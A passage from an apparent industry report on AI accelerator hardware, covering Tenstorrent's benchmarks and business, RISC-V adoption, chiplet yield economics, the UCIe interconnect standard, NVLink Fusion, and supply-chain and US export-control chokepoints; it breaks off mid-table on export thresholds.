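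| 32 Wormhole chips (the previous generation) | Llama 3.3 70B | 1,091 tokens/s in total for 32 requests | Haimaker |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | a large DeepSeek model | up to 65 times the output of Nvidia's older H100, both with 8-bit numbers | SemiAnalysis |

Wccftech reported that the DeepSeek test used sixteen Galaxy servers. Together they hold 512 chips and cost $1.76 million at the launch price or $2.56 million at the later one. Futurum Group reported a lower speed for DeepSeek, 308 tokens per second per user. In July, Tenstorrent (2026) raised its own figure to more than 400 and reported 900 for another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, which it said was three times the speed on GPUs.

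These speeds are high for the market. *InferenceX v2*, an analysis by Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, noted that a typical provider served DeepSeek-R1 at around 35 tokens per second per user. But the economics also depend on how many tokens the system produces in total. A provider can serve each user faster by handling fewer users at once, which raises the cost of every token. Tenstorrent says the DeepSeek set-up handles 8 to 64 requests together. Even if all 64 users received 350 tokens per second, which the company does not claim, the total would be 22,400 tokens per second, or 44 per chip.

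SemiAnalysis's results for total output at different speeds per user help explain Tenstorrent's choice of market. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 NVL72 rack produced nearly three times as much as a GPU of the same generation in an ordinary server. By 130, the rack had almost no advantage left and cost more per token. Tenstorrent is thus selling high speed per user, where Nvidia's big racks do worst. It will probably face competition there, because Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack that uses technology from the fast-inference company Groq, was already in production by the time of a chip conference that summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

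*Tenstorrent Wormhole (32x)* (2026), an outside test of the older Wormhole chips, also shows a trade-off between total output and response time. At peak total output, users waited an average of 5.6 seconds for the first token.

None of these tests is an independent comparison of Galaxy and an Nvidia rack on the same model at the same speed per user. On the available evidence, Blackhole is a competent chip with old manufacturing technology and modest memory, at a price that suits some customers. A single Blackhole does not match one of Nvidia's best accelerators, and Tenstorrent does not design it to do so.

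### RISC-V inside Nvidia, Google and Meta

The companies that Tenstorrent hopes to displace also use RISC-V. Nvidia replaced its proprietary control cores with RISC-V ones, and said at a 2024 conference that each of its chips contains 10 to 40 of them. Its GPUs still use Nvidia's own instructions for matrix arithmetic. Customers never programmed either kind of control core, so they had little reason to notice the change.

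In July 2025, Nvidia's Frans Sijstermans presented a plan in Shanghai to bring CUDA to RISC-V. The plan applies only to the host processor, where it makes RISC-V a third option after x86 and Arm.

In April 2026 Nvidia also invested in SiFive, a supplier of such hosts, as part of a $400 million funding round. SiFive has said it will support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's scheme for attaching other companies' chips to its GPUs. Nvidia already designs Arm CPUs and agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel, which is to build x86 CPUs for it. Nvidia makes most of its money from GPUs, so it gains if the processor beside them becomes cheap and easy to replace.

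Google has also combined RISC-V with its own accelerators. In 2022, SiFive and Google engineers described a design that pairs X280 cores with the matrix units from Google's TPU. Much as in Blackhole, general-purpose cores handle control and separate circuits do the multiplications.

Meta's accelerators, called MTIA, follow a similar plan. The first generation, which Meta's engineers described in 2023, had 64 processing elements, each with two RISC-V cores and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, data movement and other common operations. One core had the vector extension and could do some arithmetic itself. The second generation, which Meta announced in 2024, kept the two cores in each element. Meta built both generations mainly to choose posts and advertisements for its users, and it does not sell the chips.

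Before Meta bought it, Rivos was designing a RISC-V CPU and an AI accelerator that would share the CPU's memory. It had not put a chip on general sale when reports of the purchase appeared at the end of September 2025. The purchase gave Meta a team with experience of both kinds of processor and removed a possible supplier for other companies.

### Who entered, closed or found a buyer

Five start-ups outside China set out to build RISC-V processors for data centres and became well known for it. Only Tenstorrent is still independent.

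| Company | What RISC-V did in its design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tenstorrent | Baby cores direct separate matrix units | Has shipped three generations; raised $1.5 billion in October 2026 |
| Esperanto | More than 1,000 small cores, each with its own vector and matrix instructions | Shipped small numbers; closed in 2025 |
| Untether AI | More than 1,400 cores placed beside memory | Sold accelerator cards; closed in June 2025, and AMD hired its engineers |
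| Ventana | Server CPU | Qualcomm bought it in December 2025 |
| Rivos | CPU with an attached accelerator | Meta bought it |

The list is skewed towards companies that advertised their use of RISC-V. Many others use it for control cores without publicising it, so more than five companies have tried it.

Tenstorrent came close to being acquired in 2026. In May, Bloomberg reported takeover talks with companies including Intel and Qualcomm. A month later, *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report of a Qualcomm deal at $8–10 billion. Keller publicly denied it in July, according to TechNews' *傳高通百億美元收購 Tenstorrent？* (2026). In October, Tenstorrent raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion. According to *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks* (Dina, 2026), Keller told Bloomberg that the company had chosen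 to raise money instead of selling. That remark suggests a sale had been a real possibility, so his July denial may have been narrower than it sounded. The valuation was more than double the company's 2024 valuation but well below the reported Qualcomm price.

Tenstorrent's business is still small. In its 2025 slides, the company expected revenue of about $200 million for that year, up from just over $40 million in 2024. Its largest installation, at the Japanese company ai&, has more than 120 Galaxy servers. At list prices, 120 would cost $13–19 million. They can do as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as about eight GB300 NVL72 racks and have as much memory bandwidth as three or four. Hemmadi notes that a former Tenstorrent executive, David Bennett, founded ai&. Another early customer, the trading firm Virtu Financial, also invested in the October round. Customers with such ties are useful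 to a young company, but they are weaker evidence of demand than a large, unconnected buyer would be.

### How much the free instruction set explains

The free ISA matters most for companies that sell CPU cores. Arm's licensees cannot normally design an Arm-compatible core and license it to others, so SiFive could not have built its business on Arm, nor could Tenstorrent have built its second business, licensing. Tenstorrent's licensing customers include Samsung and LG, and it offers its Ascalon CPU under two licences. The standard licence provides an encrypted design that the customer may configure but not alter. The other includes the source code and permission to change it, including the instructions. According to Tenstorrent's slides, licensing orders totalled about $150 million over eight months, although that figure covers its AI cores as well as its CPUs.

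Ventana's use of RISC-V also helps explain why Qualcomm bought it. Arm sued Qualcomm in 2022 over licences for CPU designs that Qualcomm had acquired with another start-up. Qualcomm won most of the case, but the dispute gave it a clear reason to want a CPU team whose work does not depend on Arm. Meta's interest in Rivos is harder to separate from the general competition for chip designers.

An accelerator company's choice of ISA explains very little about how it fared. Esperanto relied on RISC-V for arithmetic, more than any other company in the table, and it closed. Nvidia uses RISC-V only for control and dominates the market, as it did when its control cores were proprietary. Companies that invented their own ISAs have had equally mixed results. SoftBank bought the British accelerator company Graphcore in 2024, and Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder at the end of 2025.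 Survival probably depended more on whether a company could raise enough money for several generations of chips and find customers before the money ran out.

RISC-V could still have led more teams to try building AI accelerators. A small team reaches its first prototype sooner if it can download a compiler and license a control core from one of several competing suppliers, and some founders might not have started otherwise. If so, the effect would appear in the number of young companies rather than in the list of successful ones, and it would be hard to separate from the effect of the money that flowed into AI chips in the same years.

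So far, RISC-V accelerators built outside China have done little to weaken American control over AI chip design. Esperanto, Ventana and Rivos were American from the start, Tenstorrent moved to the United States, and Untether's Canadian engineers went to AMD. The buyers are also American. Tenstorrent licenses its designs to Asian companies and supplies the CPU chiplet for a Japanese programme at Rapidus, a new foundry that aims to make 2-nanometre chips. A licensee in Japan or South Korea that has the source code can continue to develop the design by itself, but US export rules can still apply to the supplier and its technology.

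After Esperanto closed, a start-up called Ainekko acquired its designs and began to release them as open source. The designs belong to an older generation that TSMC made on a 7-nanometre process, and building chips from them still requires a foundry, memory and a lot of engineering. But people can study a published design without a licence, and no government can withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

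## How chiplets and UCIe work, and whether firms can mix them

Each Blackhole chip is a single piece of silicon, but many of the largest accelerators now combine several. Nvidia's B200 has two large logic dies and AMD's MI300X has twelve smaller ones, not counting memory. In each product, one company designed all the logic dies and the link between them. The companies behind UCIe hope for a market in which a designer makes one chiplet and buys the rest ready-made. Such a market could save a new accelerator company far more than a free instruction set does, because other firms would already have paid to design and verify most of the chiplets and make their masks.

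### Why designers split a chip

A foundry prints many copies of a die on one silicon wafer. Dust and other flaws land on the wafer more or less at random, and a single flaw in the wrong place can ruin a die. The simplest formula for the yield, which is the share of dies that work, is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of harmful defects per unit of area. A × D is the average number of defects on a die, and the exponential gives the chance that a die has none.

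Suppose an accelerator needs 8 cm² of logic, which is close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. At 0.1 defects per cm², 45% of the dies work, so the foundry has to process 17.8 cm² of silicon for each good one. The designer could instead split the logic into four dies, each 2.2 cm² rather than 2 to make room for the links between them. Now 80% of the dies work, and four good ones need 11 cm². The saving depends on testing the dies before assembly, so that a defect wastes 2.2 cm² of silicon instead of 8.

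| Defects per cm² | Yield of one 8 cm² die | Silicon per good product | Yield of each 2.2 cm² die | Silicon per good set of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 17.8 cm² | 80% | 11 cm² |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 437 cm² | 33% | 26 cm² |

At the higher defect density, the single die is impractical to make, while the four small ones are feasible but expensive. Splitting a chip into smaller dies helps most when the manufacturing process has many defects, which is one reason chiplets appeal to companies that cannot use the best foundries.

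The figure of 437 is too pessimistic because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies with none. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022), a cost model from Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses the formula (1 + A × D / c)^−c, in which a small c means strong clustering. If c is 3, the single die needs 102 cm² at the higher defect density and the four dies need 22 cm², so the advantage is about fivefold instead of seventeenfold. Disabling faulty units narrows the gap further.

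*UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Rea and Choudhary, 2025), a presentation for the consortium that maintains the standard, lists reasons to use chiplets besides yield: some products are too large for one exposure, and one die can be reused in several products. A designer can also choose a different manufacturing process for each die. For example, circuits that drive signals off the chip gain little from the newest process, so they can go on a cheaper die.

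### Losses in assembly

A packager can ruin good dies by joining them badly. In Feng and Ma's model, each die bonds successfully with a certain probability, as does the interposer underneath, and the probabilities multiply. Suppose every bond succeeds 99% of the time. An accelerator with four logic dies and eight memory stacks needs 13 bonds, including one for the interposer, so 88% of the packages work, and the logic silicon used per working product rises from 11 cm² to 12.5 cm². A single large die with the same memory needs 10 bonds, so 90% of the packages work, and the figure rises from 17.8 cm² to 19.7 cm². Splitting the die still saves about 7 cm² of logic silicon per working product, but slightly more of the four-die packages fail, and each failure also wastes eight expensive memory stacks.

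Tests before assembly also miss some faults. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) accounts for defective dies that pass these tests. If 1% of the accepted dies and memory stacks were defective, the share of working packages in the four-die example would fall from 88% to 78%.

Each bond in turn consists of many tiny connections. The cost model *CATCH* (2025) calculates the chance that every pin works by raising the success rate of a single pin to the power of the number of pins. With 100,000 pins, a failure rate of one in ten million per pin spoils 1% of packages. Designers can add spare connections to compensate for failed ones. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) estimates that packaging a 60-chiplet accelerator costs 1.62 times as much as packaging a single-die one when 99% of bonds succeed, and 1.28 times as much when practically all do. In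 both cases, the savings on silicon covered the extra packaging cost.

Feng and Ma checked their model against AMD's processors, one of the best-known commercial uses of chiplets. Splitting the processors into chiplets saved up to half the cost of the dies, but packaging then made up 30% of the cost of a 16-core product. The benefit shrank as TSMC's 7-nanometre process matured and defects became rarer. Using more chiplets also brings diminishing returns. For an 800 mm² design at 5 nanometres, going from three chiplets to five saved less than 10% more on defects and added overhead.

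For a new company, the fixed costs are probably more important than any of this. Each chiplet design needs its own physical design and masks. Feng and Ma found that splitting an 800 mm² chip at 5 nanometres into two chiplets saved money only from about two million units. Few start-ups will sell that many accelerators. Reusing a chiplet spreads its fixed costs over several products. In another of their examples, a company makes three products from one, two and four copies of the same chiplet, and saves nearly three-quarters of the chip design cost of the largest. A start-up with one product cannot do this alone. It would have to buy chiplets that other companies also buy, which requires a link that all of them support.

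### How UCIe carries data

The UCIe consortium formed in March 2022, with a first specification that came from Intel. Its founders included Intel's main rivals and the largest foundries, and Alibaba and Nvidia joined the board later that year. The standard has three layers. When one chiplet sends data to its neighbour, the data passes through them in this order:

1. The protocol layer puts the request into a format that both chiplets understand. This can be PCIe or CXL, which servers already use to connect processors with other devices and memory, or a format of the designer's own.
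2. The die-to-die adapter packs the data into blocks of 256 bytes and adds a checksum to each. The adapter on the other side recalculates the checksum and requests the block again if the two differ.
3. The physical layer spreads the bits over parallel wires, called lanes, and sends a clock signal beside them so that the receiver knows when to read each bit. A separate slow channel sets up the link when the package starts.

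The lanes come in groups called modules. In the densest side-by-side version, a module has 64 data lanes in each direction. A 256-byte block is 2,048 bits, so each lane carries 32 bits, which takes one nanosecond at 32 gigabits per second (Gb/s). A designer who wants even less delay, or does not need the error checking, can bypass the adapter.

In *On-Package Memory with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe)*, Das Sharma, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) put the round trip through all these circuits at about 3 nanoseconds, compared with the 6 nanoseconds they measured for their own HBM3 interface.

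UCIe supports three ways of placing the dies. The figures below are the consortium's, as Rea and Choudhary presented them.

| | Standard package | Advanced package | Stacked (UCIe-3D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the dies | Side by side on an ordinary organic substrate | Side by side, with fine silicon wiring between them | On top of one another |
| Data lanes per module, each way | 16 | 64 | 80, or fewer |
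| Rate per lane | 4–64 Gb/s | 4–64 Gb/s | Up to 4 Gb/s |
| Spacing of the bumps | 100–130 micrometres | 25–55 micrometres | Up to 25, ideally under 10 |
| Maximum reach | 25 mm | 2 mm | Direct contact |
| Target energy per bit | 0.5–0.75 picojoules | 0.25–0.5 picojoules | Under 0.05 picojoules |

Bumps are the small balls of metal that connect a die to what lies beneath it. Their spacing largely determines how much data can leave a die, because a link has to fit along the die's edge. At the highest rate, a standard package carries 370 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for each millimetre of edge, and an advanced package carries 2,634, about seven times as much. A company that cannot get advanced packaging can still use UCIe, but its dies have to exchange much less data or use much more of their edge for links.

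The consortium has released a new version almost every year, and each works with the older ones.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2022 | Standard and advanced packages, up to 32 Gb/s per lane |
| 1.1 | August 2023 | Error checking for designers' own protocols, cheaper bump layouts, better compliance testing |
| 2.0 | August 2024 | Stacked dies, a common way to test and manage chiplets |
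| 3.0 | August 2025 | 48 and 64 Gb/s per lane, shared signals for overheating and emergency shutdown |
| 4.0 | November 2026 | A memory protocol, protection against false reports of a chiplet's state |

Products lag well behind these dates because a chip usually takes three or four years to design, as ServeTheHome pointed out when version 3.0 appeared. Few products can yet contain anything newer than the first versions.

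UCIe is also open in a narrower sense than RISC-V. Anyone may request the specification, but the consortium gives intellectual property protections only to members. An "adopter" member gets the final specifications and may implement them with those protections. A "contributor" can also join the working groups and see drafts. A non-member can read how the link works but has no such assurance about members' patents. As with RISC-V, a designer still has to build or license the circuits.

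### A UCIe module beside a memory stack

An advanced module with 64 lanes, each running at 32 Gb/s, carries 2,048 Gb/s, or 256 GB/s, in each direction. UCIe 3.0's top rate doubles that to 512 GB/s. A standard module with 16 lanes carries 64 GB/s in each direction at 32 Gb/s per lane.

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data wires that each carry up to 8 Gb/s, or about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s) in total, according to JEDEC. The wires can carry data in either direction, but only one direction at a time. To read data at the full rate, a chiplet would need eight advanced UCIe modules running at 32 Gb/s per wire, or four at 64 Gb/s. Based on dimensions from Das Sharma and colleagues, the eight modules would take up about 3.1 mm of the die's edge, compared with 8 mm for an HBM4 interface.

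They propose to use this difference by connecting memory to processors over UCIe. The memory dies could stay as they are, with a new logic die between them and the processor. They estimate that this would provide up to ten times the bandwidth density of existing approaches and use as little as a third of the power. The authors work for Intel and AMD, and Das Sharma has chaired the consortium, so they have an interest in the result. They also had to project the figures for the newest memory from older designs. However, they made assumptions that favor HBM, such as no delay when its wires change direction.

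Version 4.0 includes a memory protocol of this kind. According to TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*, up to 15 of every 16 bytes on the link can be data. The most important use for newcomers could be connecting LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops. HBM costs five to ten times as much per bit, Das Sharma and colleagues note, and a faster link could make LPDDR good enough for more accelerators. The protocol is only a specification so far, and a memory company still has to make a part that uses it.

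*JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* (Shilov, 2026) describes SPHBM4, a form of HBM4 with 512 data wires instead of 2,048. Each wire has to run about four times as fast to keep the same bandwidth, but the wires can be far enough apart for an ordinary organic substrate. An accelerator maker could then attach the memory without a silicon interposer. It would still have to buy the memory, because SPHBM4 uses the same memory dies as HBM4.

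### What a common link leaves unsettled

UCIe fixes the positions of the link's bumps. Every advanced module is about 0.39 mm wide along the edge of the die, whatever its bump spacing, so that modules with different spacings can line up. The standard does not set the die's size, how many modules it has, which edge they are on, or where its power bumps go. So a company that replaces one supplier's chiplet with another's will often need a new interposer or substrate, even if both chiplets fully comply with the standard. Stacked dies are even more demanding because their bumps have to match exactly.

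Power raises a similar problem, because two chiplets that communicate perfectly may still need changes before the same package can power both. The package designer has to know what voltages each chiplet needs and how suddenly its demand can rise, and has to arrange the supply so that a surge in one chiplet does not disturb another.

Heat passes between neighbouring chiplets regardless of who designed them. UCIe 3.0 lets chiplets share a wire on which any of them can signal that it has reached its temperature limit. Every chiplet in the group then slows to a level agreed in advance. A second wire can cut the power altogether. These measures prevent damage, but an accelerator chiplet may miss its advertised speed because another company's chiplet beside it runs hot. The two suppliers would have to agree beforehand on how much heat each chiplet may produce.

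Early versions of UCIe had few security features. The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024) defines only access control, which limits who may use a chiplet's management functions. Version 4.0 lets the rest of the package verify a chiplet's reported state and protects management messages from tampering. Given the usual design times, chiplets with these features will probably not be common before about 2030. Even then, the features can verify that a chiplet is running the expected firmware, but not that its designer left no hidden fault in the circuits, so they will do little to reassure a buyer who distrusts the supplier or its government.

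Testing has improved more. Since version 2.0, a chiplet can have a standard hub through which engineers can reach its test and fault-finding circuits after assembly. Before assembly, a buyer also wants to know how thorough the supplier's tests were and how many bad dies they missed, but the supplier may regard its yields as a trade secret.

The hardest question may be who pays when a finished package fails. Suppose a chiplet costs $500 and has a 1% chance of ruining a package worth $20,000. The expected loss is $200, or 40% of the chiplet's price. The chiplet's maker will not want to insure the whole package at that price, and a small buyer may be unable to bear the loss or prove which die failed first. UCIe's technical layers do not cover liability, so the companies have to settle it by contract. Large accelerator makers and memory companies have done so for HBM, but they trade in huge quantities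 and have worked together for years, while a start-up with a small first order is in a much weaker position.

### Demonstrations and products

The best-known demonstration is Intel's Pike Creek, a test package from September 2023. It connected a die that Intel made with its own UCIe circuits to a die that TSMC made with UCIe circuits from Synopsys. The link worked, but both dies were built only to test it, and Intel and Synopsys had planned the experiment together.

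BTW Media sensibly ranks such evidence from weakest to strongest. A working physical link is the weakest, followed by a working protocol and then a package that engineers can manage throughout its life. The strongest would be a component that a customer can replace without new software or contracts. Pike Creek is near the bottom of this ranking, but hopes for a chiplet market depend on components that can be replaced this way.

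Companies have also begun to use UCIe to connect their own dies. The South Korean start-up Rebellions used it to connect four identical dies in its Rebel-Quad accelerator. Rebellions still had to design the dies, but it did not have to invent a link, which is a real help to a small company. The largest designers need this help less. Nvidia, for example, connects the two dies of its B200 with its own link.

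Chips from unrelated firms have shared a package without UCIe. In 2018, Intel sold a laptop processor that combined its own CPU with a graphics chip from AMD, its main rival, and a stack of HBM. The CPU and the graphics chip communicated over ordinary PCIe. The product worked because Intel bought the graphics chips, assembled the package and took responsibility for the finished product. Few companies wanted that responsibility, and few could expect to sell enough to justify it. Evidently these obstacles, and not the lack of a common die-to-die standard, prevented more such products.

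AMD has the clearest plan for a UCIe product open to other firms' dies. In August 2026, it announced versions of its Versal RF chips, which process radio signals, with up to four standard and two advanced UCIe interfaces. Customers will be able to add other companies' chiplets, including AI accelerators, in the same package. AMD expects production chiplets in the last quarter of 2027. The interfaces follow UCIe 1.1, which will be four years old by then, so ServeTheHome's estimate of the delay looks about right. AMD also says it will extend UCIe to more of its adaptable chips "as the market matures".

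It is hard to find a package on sale today that combines UCIe chiplets developed independently by unrelated firms, and even harder to find an AI accelerator built that way. The standard has so far made it easier for a company to connect its own dies, but a start-up cannot yet build a competitive accelerator by buying ready-made chiplets.

### Chinese members and Chinese standards

Chinese companies take part in UCIe at every level. Alibaba has a seat on the board beside Intel, AMD, Nvidia and TSMC. The consortium's 2024 list of more than 130 members includes over twenty companies from mainland China. They include the memory maker CXMT, the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu, the phone-chip designer Unisoc, the CPU designer Zhaoxin and a subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Several smaller members, such as Innosilicon and M Square, sell interface circuits. A Chinese designer may therefore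 be able to license a UCIe link without an American supplier, although a 16 Gb/s link in an older manufacturing process is much easier to make than a 64 Gb/s link in a new process.

The member list does not include SMIC, China's largest foundry, or the accelerator designer Cambricon. Huawei is not listed under its own name, but its American research company, Futurewei, is a member. Huawei's Ascend 910C puts two processor dies in one package, and because Huawei designs both dies, it does not need a public standard to join them.

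China has also written its own standards. In December 2022, the China Electronics Standardization Association released a chiplet interface specification drafted by a group of Chinese companies and research institutes. In 2023, a second group, with ties to Tsinghua University, released the Advanced Cost-driven Chiplet Interface, designed to suit the substrates and packaging that Chinese suppliers could already make. In August 2025, the government issued a voluntary national standard for chiplet interfaces, which took effect in March 2026. Like UCIe, it has separate layers for the protocol, reliable data transfer and the physical link, with versions for ordinary and advanced packaging.

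These standards give Chinese companies a fallback if American members ever had to exclude them from UCIe's work. The harm from exclusion would be limited, because the companies would keep their copies of the specification and two Chinese dies can use any link their designers agree on. But a separate standard cannot give them access to chiplets that foreign companies design for UCIe. That loss is small as long as few such chiplets are for sale. If a real market developed, the loss would grow, and Chinese designers would have a reason to support both standards on the same die, although this would take up more area.

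For a Chinese accelerator, yield matters more than the choice of standard. A company that must use a defect-prone process benefits greatly from splitting its design into chiplets, whether it connects them with UCIe, a Chinese standard or a private link. Splitting the design does not avoid US export controls, because the rules count the dies in a package together. It also adds assembly work, with the bonding losses described above, and requires advanced packaging for the dies to exchange data quickly.

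### Other open efforts

Several groups are trying to settle matters that UCIe leaves open. Arm's Chiplet System Architecture, published in January 2025, describes how to divide a system among chiplets and how they should share functions such as memory access, start-up and security. The first version was for chips with Arm processors. In October 2025, Arm gave a more general version to the Open Compute Project, an association of companies that share designs for data-centre equipment. This version does not depend on any one instruction set, so a RISC-V chiplet could follow it too.

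The Open Compute Project had already developed Bunch of Wires, a simpler die-to-die link that works with cheaper packaging. It has also worked with JEDEC on a standard file format for a chiplet's size, power, heat and electrical behaviour. This addresses one of the practical obstacles to mixing chiplets, because a package designer can use the data to check whether two chiplets fit together before anyone pays for masks.

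Tenstorrent has the most direct commercial interest of the companies in this field because it wants to sell chiplets as well as complete chips. Its 2025 slides listed two planned for 2026: Quasar, with 32 of its AI cores, and Athena, with RISC-V CPUs. A customer could combine several Quasars to get the computing power it wanted. In October 2025, the company also launched the Open Chiplet Atlas, a free architecture intended to make chiplets from different companies work together, from the physical link up to the software. A small supplier has good reason to give away such an architecture, since nobody will build a package around its chiplets if no others are compatible with them. But its competitors have the same incentive, and each has an architecture it would prefer the industry to adopt.

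### NVLink Fusion

Nvidia offers other firms a different option through NVLink, its proprietary link between processors. In Nvidia's newest racks, NVLink connects 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. Under NVLink Fusion, which began in 2025, partners get the link either as licensed circuits for their own chips or as a separate chiplet, according to ServeTheHome's *SiFive To Adopt NVLInk Fusion For Future Data Center RISC-V CPU Designs*.

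The licensed circuits, called NVLink-C2C, mainly suit CPU designers such as SiFive. They connect a CPU to an Nvidia GPU and keep the two processors' views of memory consistent, so that neither works on outdated data. Accelerator makers have more use for the chiplet. According to Nvidia, this small die sits in the same package as the partner's die, communicates with it over UCIe and translates the traffic into NVLink. If these products reach the market in volume, attaching other companies' accelerators to Nvidia's network may be one of the first large uses of UCIe between unrelated firms.

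This route appeals to newcomers partly because Nvidia promises each accelerator 3 TB/s of bandwidth to the others in the rack. If that figure counts both directions, as Nvidia's usually do, carrying it would take six advanced UCIe modules at 32 Gb/s. The partner also gets a proven rack, with power supply, cooling and a supply chain. The start-up d-Matrix has chosen this route for its next accelerator, Raptor. It will design the accelerator itself but plans to rely on Nvidia for much of the equipment around it, including CPUs, network cards and switches. Other partners include Amazon's cloud business, Intel, Samsung and MediaTek.

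UALink is an open specification for links between accelerators, backed by AMD and other Nvidia competitors. StorageNewsletter reports that it complies with UCIe 3.0. A UALink chiplet could in principle replace Nvidia's, but the UALink consortium was still planning its programmes to test whether different companies' products work together, while Nvidia already sells full racks of its own products.

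NVLink Fusion therefore makes it easier for firms to enter the accelerator business but harder for them to stop relying on Nvidia. Nvidia decides who may join, and US export controls cover the circuits and chiplets it supplies. A designer in South Korea or Japan may readily accept those terms. A Chinese designer that wants an accelerator neither American companies nor the US government can block would also have to replace the Nvidia die, because the open part of the package ends at the UCIe link.

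## What a designer must still obtain from a few suppliers

Suppose a new firm wants to sell a data-centre accelerator and uses open standards wherever it can. It downloads RISC-V cores for control, designs its own matrix units and splits the logic among four 2.2 cm² dies joined by UCIe links. Eight stacks of HBM sit beside the dies in the package. The firm does not need to buy a processor licence or invent a die-to-die link, but it still has to buy or build everything in the table below. How hard that is depends on where the firm is, so it helps to imagine one such firm in Seoul and another in Shanghai.

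| Input | Share of the leading suppliers | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|
| EDA tools | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens: about three-quarters of world sales | Tools for some steps, no complete set for the most advanced chips |
| Interface circuits | Arm, Synopsys, Cadence and Alphawave: 75% of sales of all licensed designs | Several small suppliers, stronger in older processes |
| Foundry | TSMC: 72.5% | SMIC, with 5.4% |
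| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | CXMT, which is only starting limited production |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC: about 70% of CoWoS-class capacity | SJSemi, JCET and others |
| Software | Nvidia, for its own chips | Each designer writes its own |

### Design software and the restriction of May 2025

The firm needs EDA tools first, because it cannot produce a layout without them. The US government withheld them from China for a few weeks in 2025, which is the best evidence of how quickly a design chokepoint takes effect.

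Instead of publishing a rule, BIS sent letters to individual suppliers, which let it impose a licence requirement immediately. Cadence's letter was dated 23 May, and Synopsys received one on 29 May (Synopsys, 2025). Cadence now needed a licence to supply EDA software and technology whenever a party to the transaction was in China, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). On that wording, a foreign company's design office in Shanghai lost its supply along with the Chinese companies. The same requirement applied to Chinese military users anywhere in the world.

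The suppliers had little warning. On the day the news broke, Synopsys's chief executive denied receiving a letter, and the company kept its financial forecast for the year. It soon suspended the forecast, according to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*. BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, 40 days after the date on Cadence's letter. Siemens quickly restored full access and resumed sales, according to Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). Cadence was still restoring access when Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) appeared on 7 July.

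So the supply of tools can stop within days, but the effect on chips takes much longer to appear. A design team usually runs the software on its own servers under a licence that lasts a few years, and it can keep working for a while without updates or support. Since an advanced chip takes 12 to 24 months to design, an interruption of six weeks may not delay it. An interruption affects new projects sooner, because they need new licences and the foundry's latest design files. That September, Synopsys told investors that the restrictions had disrupted design starts in China, which is consistent with this.

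Trivium China (2025), a research firm, thought the ban would have been disproportionately disruptive if it had lasted, and saw it as a negotiating tactic. That seems right. Most of the damage would take several years, and a US government would probably struggle to maintain the ban for that long, because it would hit makers of household-appliance chips as well as AI companies, and American suppliers would lose a large market.

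The threat of US export curbs alone gives Chinese customers a reason to buy local design tools before those tools are as good as foreign ones. But in the summer of 2025, Synopsys, Siemens and Cadence still had more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). There are also free tools, such as the DARPA-funded OpenROAD, but designers use them mainly with older manufacturing processes.

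Since August 2022, a narrower control has required licences for software specialised for gate-all-around transistors, the type used in TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The Shanghai firm loses little from this as long as no foundry available to it can make such transistors.

### Circuits for the links

The firm also needs circuits for at least four kinds of link: UCIe between its dies, HBM4 for the memory, PCIe for the host processor, and Ethernet or a similar standard for other accelerators.

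These circuits are partly analogue, which makes them harder to design than matrix units. At 64 Gb/s, each bit lasts about 16 trillionths of a second. The receiver has to read the voltage near the middle of that interval, while heat, electrical noise and small differences between transistors keep shifting the signal. A specification doesn't describe how a particular foundry's transistors will behave, so the design team needs the foundry's confidential data and usually a test chip.

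The finished circuit works only in the manufacturing process the team designed it for. If the Shanghai firm lost access to TSMC and moved to SMIC, it could keep most of the code for its matrix units and RISC-V cores, but it would have to replace every link circuit. Chinese suppliers such as Innosilicon could provide some of the replacements, probably at lower speeds. The firm could tolerate slower links because it can fit more of them along the edge of each die, though this would take some extra area and power.

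The Seoul firm can buy from Synopsys or Cadence, but its dependence on American companies has grown since Qualcomm completed its purchase of Alphawave in December 2025.

### How US rules measure a chip

Before it orders any chips, the firm has to know how BIS will classify them. The relevant entry in the US control list, 3A090, got its present two groups of data-centre chips from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text as of February 2025, including the formula for total processing performance:

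TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. TPP is therefore the advertised rate, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers multiplied. A rate of 300 trillion at 16 bits gives 4,800, and so does 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result, excluding rates it reaches only by skipping zeros.

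The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with non-planar transistors, which most processes at 16 nanometres and below use, count towards the area. Without a density test, a buyer could match the computing power of a restricted chip by combining many small chips, each just under the TPP limit.

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
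|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
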